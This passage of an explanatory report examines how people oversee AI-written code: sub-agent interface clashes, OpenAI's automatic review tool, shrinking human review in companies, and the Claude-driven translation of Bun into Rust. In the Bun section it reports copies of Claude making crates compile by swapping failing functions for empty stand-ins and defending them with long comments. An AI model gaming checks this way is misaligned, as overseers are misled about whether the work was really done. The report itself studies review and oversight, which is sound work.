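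| Shared files or state | Two sub-agents use the same temporary folder | Merge warnings, records of file changes, frame conditions | Often, with the right tools |
| Unstated conventions | One function returns cents and another expects dollars | Joint tests, a reader who knows what the user wants | Only if someone raises the question |

**Signatures.** Tools can find many mismatched names and missing arguments before the program runs, but only by examining the combined code. Python lets programmers leave out the types of arguments and results, so a type checker can find a mismatch between an integer and the string "755" only if it can work out what the function returns and what its caller expects. A reviewer could require the producer to declare these types at every interface.

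The cache example passes type checks because `get_price` still takes the same argument and returns a number. A contract would need to require every function that changes a price to also discard that price's cached copy. The reviewer would then have to recheck every function that changes prices, including ones nobody edited.

A joint test of the cache is simple to run, but whoever writes it has to know that a bulk update might leave an old price in the cache. Someone who reads both patches could see this in a few lines of code. Reading every pair of units soon becomes impractical as the number of units grows, but a tool that lists which units use the same data could reduce the number of pairs to read.

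Sub-agents can interfere with each other through shared state. In one of the Claude Code runs that Li and colleagues studied, two sub-agents independently deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their tests. One replaced the other's test files, and the other carried on with the wrong files, so its test results were unreliable even though they came from running the code. A joint test might also miss the problem, because the outcome depends on which sub-agent acts first. Separate folders would prevent this clash without requiring any judgement from the reviewer. Frame conditions can state the same restriction formally if they cover files as well as memory.

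**Conventions.** Independent programmers may agree on the wrong behaviour if the specification leaves a choice open. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, an undated set of course slides, describes a small demonstration in which six agents each wrote a rate limiter. The limiter gives every client a balance of tokens, deducts tokens for each request, and refills the balance over time up to a maximum.

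The description did not specify how to handle a request that needs more tokens than the maximum. When a request needed 10 tokens and the maximum was 5, five of the six programs told the client to try again later, although the request could never succeed. Five also accepted a request that needed −1 tokens, and four of those five raised the client's balance above the maximum. A reviewer who compared the six programs and took a majority vote would have approved both mistakes.

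UT Austin recommends that an agent list such open cases before writing the code, so that a person can choose the behaviour. A test should then send an oversized request through the rate limiter to the scheduler that uses its answer, and check that the scheduler does not queue the request again. A reviewer with little programming skill could choose the behaviour, because the choice concerns what the user wants. But the agent might leave an important case off the list. In the shop's checkout program, the agent would have to notice that the currency unit is unclear before anyone could choose between cents and dollars.

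## Observation of review in working software teams

Researchers chose the tasks in the experiments above, often to provoke a particular kind of failure. Studies of working teams can show how developers review model-written code under ordinary conditions, including whether they divide it into parts. But these studies reveal much less about which defects reviewers miss, because a working team has no complete list of the defects in its code.

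### OpenAI's review tool

OpenAI runs an automatic review tool on every pull request in its internal repositories. By October 2025, the tool was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz reports that more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive, and that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments.

These percentages describe the comments and don't show what share of bugs the tool catches. Suppose the comments lead authors to fix 53 real bugs. If the code contained 60 bugs, the tool caught 88% of them, and if it contained 530, the tool caught 10%. It is also hard to tell whether a single comment is right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade the comments had trouble judging code they did not maintain. Trębacz recalls dismissing comments as wrong, then finding after an hour of close study that they were right.

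OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, the share of real bugs that the tool reports, to gain precision. Developers tend to stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. According to Trębacz, a comment is worth making if this quantity is above zero:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves an average of 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At 30%, the average is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the tool should leave the comment out, even though three in ten such comments would point to a real bug. If fixing the bug now would save ten hours, a 30% chance would easily justify the comment.

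This trade-off makes the tool pleasant to use, but a change without comments may still contain faults that fell below the threshold. Trębacz has already seen developers start treating a clean review as a sign that code is safe to deploy.

The tool cannot show what a weaker reviewer could do, because the same model writes code at OpenAI and reviews it. To check whether the tool misses problems in the model's own code, OpenAI compares how often authors act on its comments. They acted on 46% of the comments on pull requests written entirely by the model and 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz considers the tool similarly effective on both. But this comparison can't detect bugs that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing, because the tool doesn't comment on them.

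In a separate test on known bugs, the tool found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in the model's own code. The test included only bugs that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, so it could not measure how many bugs both models miss. All these figures come from OpenAI, and no outside group has checked them.

### Why the whole repository helps

Many earlier review tools received only the diff, the lines a change adds and removes, sometimes with a little surrounding code. OpenAI compared this setup with one in which GPT-5 could search the whole repository and run code. With the extra access, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Since both kinds of error fell, the access made GPT-5 better at telling good code from bad, not just more likely to comment.

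The shop's checkout program shows why access to the repository might matter. Suppose a change makes `parse_price` return cents instead of dollars. The diff contains a tidy function that matches its description. The fault appears only when the function is used with `charge`, which still expects dollars and is not part of the diff. The review model can look up where the price goes or run a test purchase if it has access to the repository, but not if it sees only `parse_price`.

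OpenAI's result is therefore evidence against reviewing units in isolation, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-5 received repository access and code execution together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Diffs also usually come without contracts, and contracts that stated the currency units would have exposed this mismatch too.

Extra context has to be relevant to be useful. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of automatic code review, reports that code snippets retrieved by a search program were often barely relevant to the issue. Models given these snippets did about as well as with the diff alone, and reliably caught only simple problems such as spelling errors. Agents that looked up what they needed had an advantage. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated tools rarely raised design or maintainability problems, and suggests that the tools lacked repository-specific knowledge.

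A reviewer who receives one unit of code and a fixed set of background material depends on whoever chose that material. If the code's producer chose it, the material might leave out the one function that makes the change wrong.

### From lines to plans and diagrams

For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about how their teams supervise AI-written code. They chose the five from 50 respondents to a survey of a Swiss university's computer science alumni. Stolze sorted the interviews into themes, and four of the interviewees later discussed the preliminary findings with the researchers.

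The interviewees described review as the bottleneck. One estimated that reviewing a program takes three to four times as long as having a model generate it in one go, and that two-thirds of his team's time goes into refining specifications. Some teams have stopped reading every line and instead check architecture plans, system overviews, and sequence diagrams, which show the order in which parts of a program call each other. When reviewers keep raising the same objection, the team turns it into an automatic check, and the program won't build if its code fails that check.

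How closely people read code depends on what could go wrong. One interviewee said that people may not need to understand a short-lived prototype line by line, but that they must understand every statement when changing the structure of a live database.

In this way of working, people check the plan for the whole and leave many of the details to tests and tools. This is almost the reverse of the proposed remedy, in which they check the parts and infer that the whole is sound. Checking the plan directs attention to the connections between units, where many integration failures arise. But a diagram is useful only to the extent that it matches the code, and sometimes a model draws it. A sequence diagram of the checkout program would show three calls in the right order even if the functions used different currency units.

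Stolze and Strässle use the term "false correctness" for code that looks right but does not fit the architecture, or that nobody can explain. One interviewee called it "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another described a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for several months without enough review. The team eventually had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. He thought that without AI the team would have produced less code and might have noticed the problem earlier.

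Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The account of the move towards diagrams comes mainly from one interviewee, Strässle, who co-authored the paper. Stolze settled the themes before Strässle joined as an author, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. Nobody measured whether people who check diagrams catch more defects than people who read code.

### Moving between a change and its parts

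*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) is a study, conducted with the toolmaker JetBrains, of what developers want when a model changes several files at once. Seventeen practitioners described their problems in a workshop, and seven of them returned to sketch a better review tool. Their main complaint was that model output looks equally confident whether the code is risky or routine, so a reviewer can't tell where to look closely.

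The resulting design has three levels. Reviewers start with an overview of the change, such as a diagram or a guided explanation. They then go through the files one at a time, with warnings about lines that developers have rarely changed and about problems that another model has flagged. At the third level, they see the change divided into "chunks", each the smallest set of edits that a developer can apply without breaking compilation or the tests.

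This definition lets a computer decide where to split the change, but the result depends on the tests. Suppose a model converts the checkout program from dollars to cents by editing both `parse_price` and `charge`. Each edit compiles without the other. Unless a test covers a whole purchase, the tool could present them as two chunks, and a reviewer who accepted only the `parse_price` edit would make the shop charge a hundred times too much.

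Heander and colleagues showed the design to workshop participants and other developers in an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because a language model appeared to have written them. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 35% had taken part in an earlier workshop. On average, the 43 rated the overview 3.5 out of 5, the file level 3.7 and the chunks 3.9. Several wrote that chunks help them understand a change even when the chunks depend on each other.

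Five respondents wanted to move freely between the views instead of following the three levels in order. This makes sense if reviewers often learn which other parts matter only while reading one part. For example, a reviewer who sees in `parse_price` that the result is in cents will want to go straight to `charge`.

The respondents watched an animated demonstration of the tool but did not use it. Their answers show that they liked the idea of dividing a change while still seeing the whole change. Although 63% expected to spend less effort on review, the study did not measure their effort or how many faults they would catch.

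### More changes and less human review

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
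| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not explain the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46.

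The pull requests also became larger, so the company was not dividing its code into smaller pieces for review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having work bypass human review, not by reviewing faster.

Human review has also declined in some open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis adjusts for how much each contributor submits, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests co-written by a person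 and an AI closed without explicit review.

Despite the reduced review, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed at the company in He and colleagues' study. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

A steady revert rate is weak evidence that quality has not declined. Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and decide to undo it instead of writing a fix. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are defective and developers find and revert half of them, giving a revert rate of 2%. If the number of defective changes doubles to 80 but less thorough review means developers find only a quarter of them, they again revert 20. The revert rate is still 2%, but the number of undiscovered defective changes has tripled from 20 to 60.

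Rapid growth in the number of pull requests can also hide faults. New pull requests are counted immediately, but their faults may take months to surface, so the revert rate can fall for a while even if the code is no better. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, but the data do not show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. He and colleagues also looked at what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written pull request, and found that developers were not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the same repository rather than a new feature. They regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out faults that take longer to appear.

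### Translating Bun into another language

One project comes closer to the proposed remedy because many copies of a model wrote and reviewed separate parts of the same program. Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. Sumner created Bun and has worked at Anthropic since it bought the project in December 2025.

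The translation took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows, with up to four running at once and 16 copies of Claude in each. The translation added just over a million lines, more than a person could read in 11 days at one line per second without stopping.

Sumner divided the work differently at each stage.

| Stage | One piece of work | Main check besides AI review |
|---|---|---|
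| Translating | One of 1,448 source files | None yet, as the code did not run |
| Compiling | One of about 100 crates, which Rust compiles separately | The Rust compiler |
| First runs | One Bun command that crashed | Running the command |
| Testing | One failing test file | Bun's existing tests |

Before the translation began, Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating common patterns. Claude then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory and recorded this in a second document. Every copy of Claude could consult both documents, so none had to invent its own conventions.

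The copies still interfered with each other. Within minutes, one ran a command that sets aside unfinished changes, and another ran one that discards them. Sumner banned such commands and spread the work over four copies of the repository. The original code had circular dependencies, which he had to remove before splitting it into crates. Doing so exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The compiler could then find many of the mismatched names and types between separately translated files.

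When Sumner asked copies of Claude to make every crate compile, some passed the compiler check by replacing some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, and they added long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. In Sumner's published examples, they saw only the diff and still caught serious bugs. In one, the code scheduled a connection to be closed later by the libuv library but freed the connection's memory immediately, so libuv would have used memory that was no longer valid.

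This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that a diff is not enough, because libuv is widely used and a model may have learned how it behaves in training. A model is much less likely to have learned an unwritten rule about Bun's own code.

The main check was Bun's own test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version as well as the original. It makes more than a million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed; two days later, 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. He also read much of the code side by side with the original.

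Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig program added a file to a list inside an assertion, a check that a condition is true. Rust removes this kind of assertion from release versions, including any action inside it. The released program therefore never added the file, and automatic page updates stopped working in some projects. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would have seen nearly identical code.

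Another fault came from unfinished work. One file used 64 as a placeholder where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real number, but nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. The lower limit also exposed an old error that Claude had copied from the Zig version.

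### An unusually favourable case

Most software projects don't start with a working version of the program they are meant to produce. Bun's translation did, so almost any question about what the new code should do could be answered by reading the old code. Similarly, someone translating a working checkout program could check the old version to see whether `charge` expects cents or dollars.

The old program was also already divided into parts. Its files worked together, so Claude could translate them separately without designing most of the interfaces. The tests were independent of the new code and covered the combined program. For a new feature, someone has to decide what the user wants, divide the code into parts and write the tests, and a mistake in any of these steps can affect everything that follows.

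Sumner had written the first version of Bun, and the reviewing copies of Claude were as capable as those writing the code, so neither was a weak reviewer. The project shows that an expert can supervise far more code than he can read when he has a reference program and strong tests, but it provides little evidence about a reviewer who has neither.

Sumner also works for the company that sells the model, and a failed translation would have been less likely to lead to a public report. Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which includes Bun. This confirms that people are using the new version, but not that it is free of serious faults.

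### Costs and undiscovered defects

Observation is a good way to learn what review practices cost. Sumner estimates that model usage for the Bun translation cost about $165,000 at public prices. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Such records also show which code people no longer read.

Defects enter the records only once somebody finds them. The 19 regressions in Bun are those that someone noticed, and the same is true of every reverted change and every comment that led to a fix.

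Reviewers may also not know what they have missed. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that programmers who write code themselves soon find out if they have misunderstood the system, because their changes fail. A reviewer can approve a model's change that passes its tests without such a check on their understanding. Spinellis bases this argument on psychological research showing that people often overestimate how well they can explain how everyday devices work. He did not test it on code reviewers.

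A team could estimate its catch rate by planting known faults in ordinary changes, as some of the experimenters did. Before release, it would have to remove any planted faults that reviewers missed. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and they take up reviewers' time, but they would give the team a count of missed defects, which neither OpenAI's figures nor He and colleagues' company records can provide.
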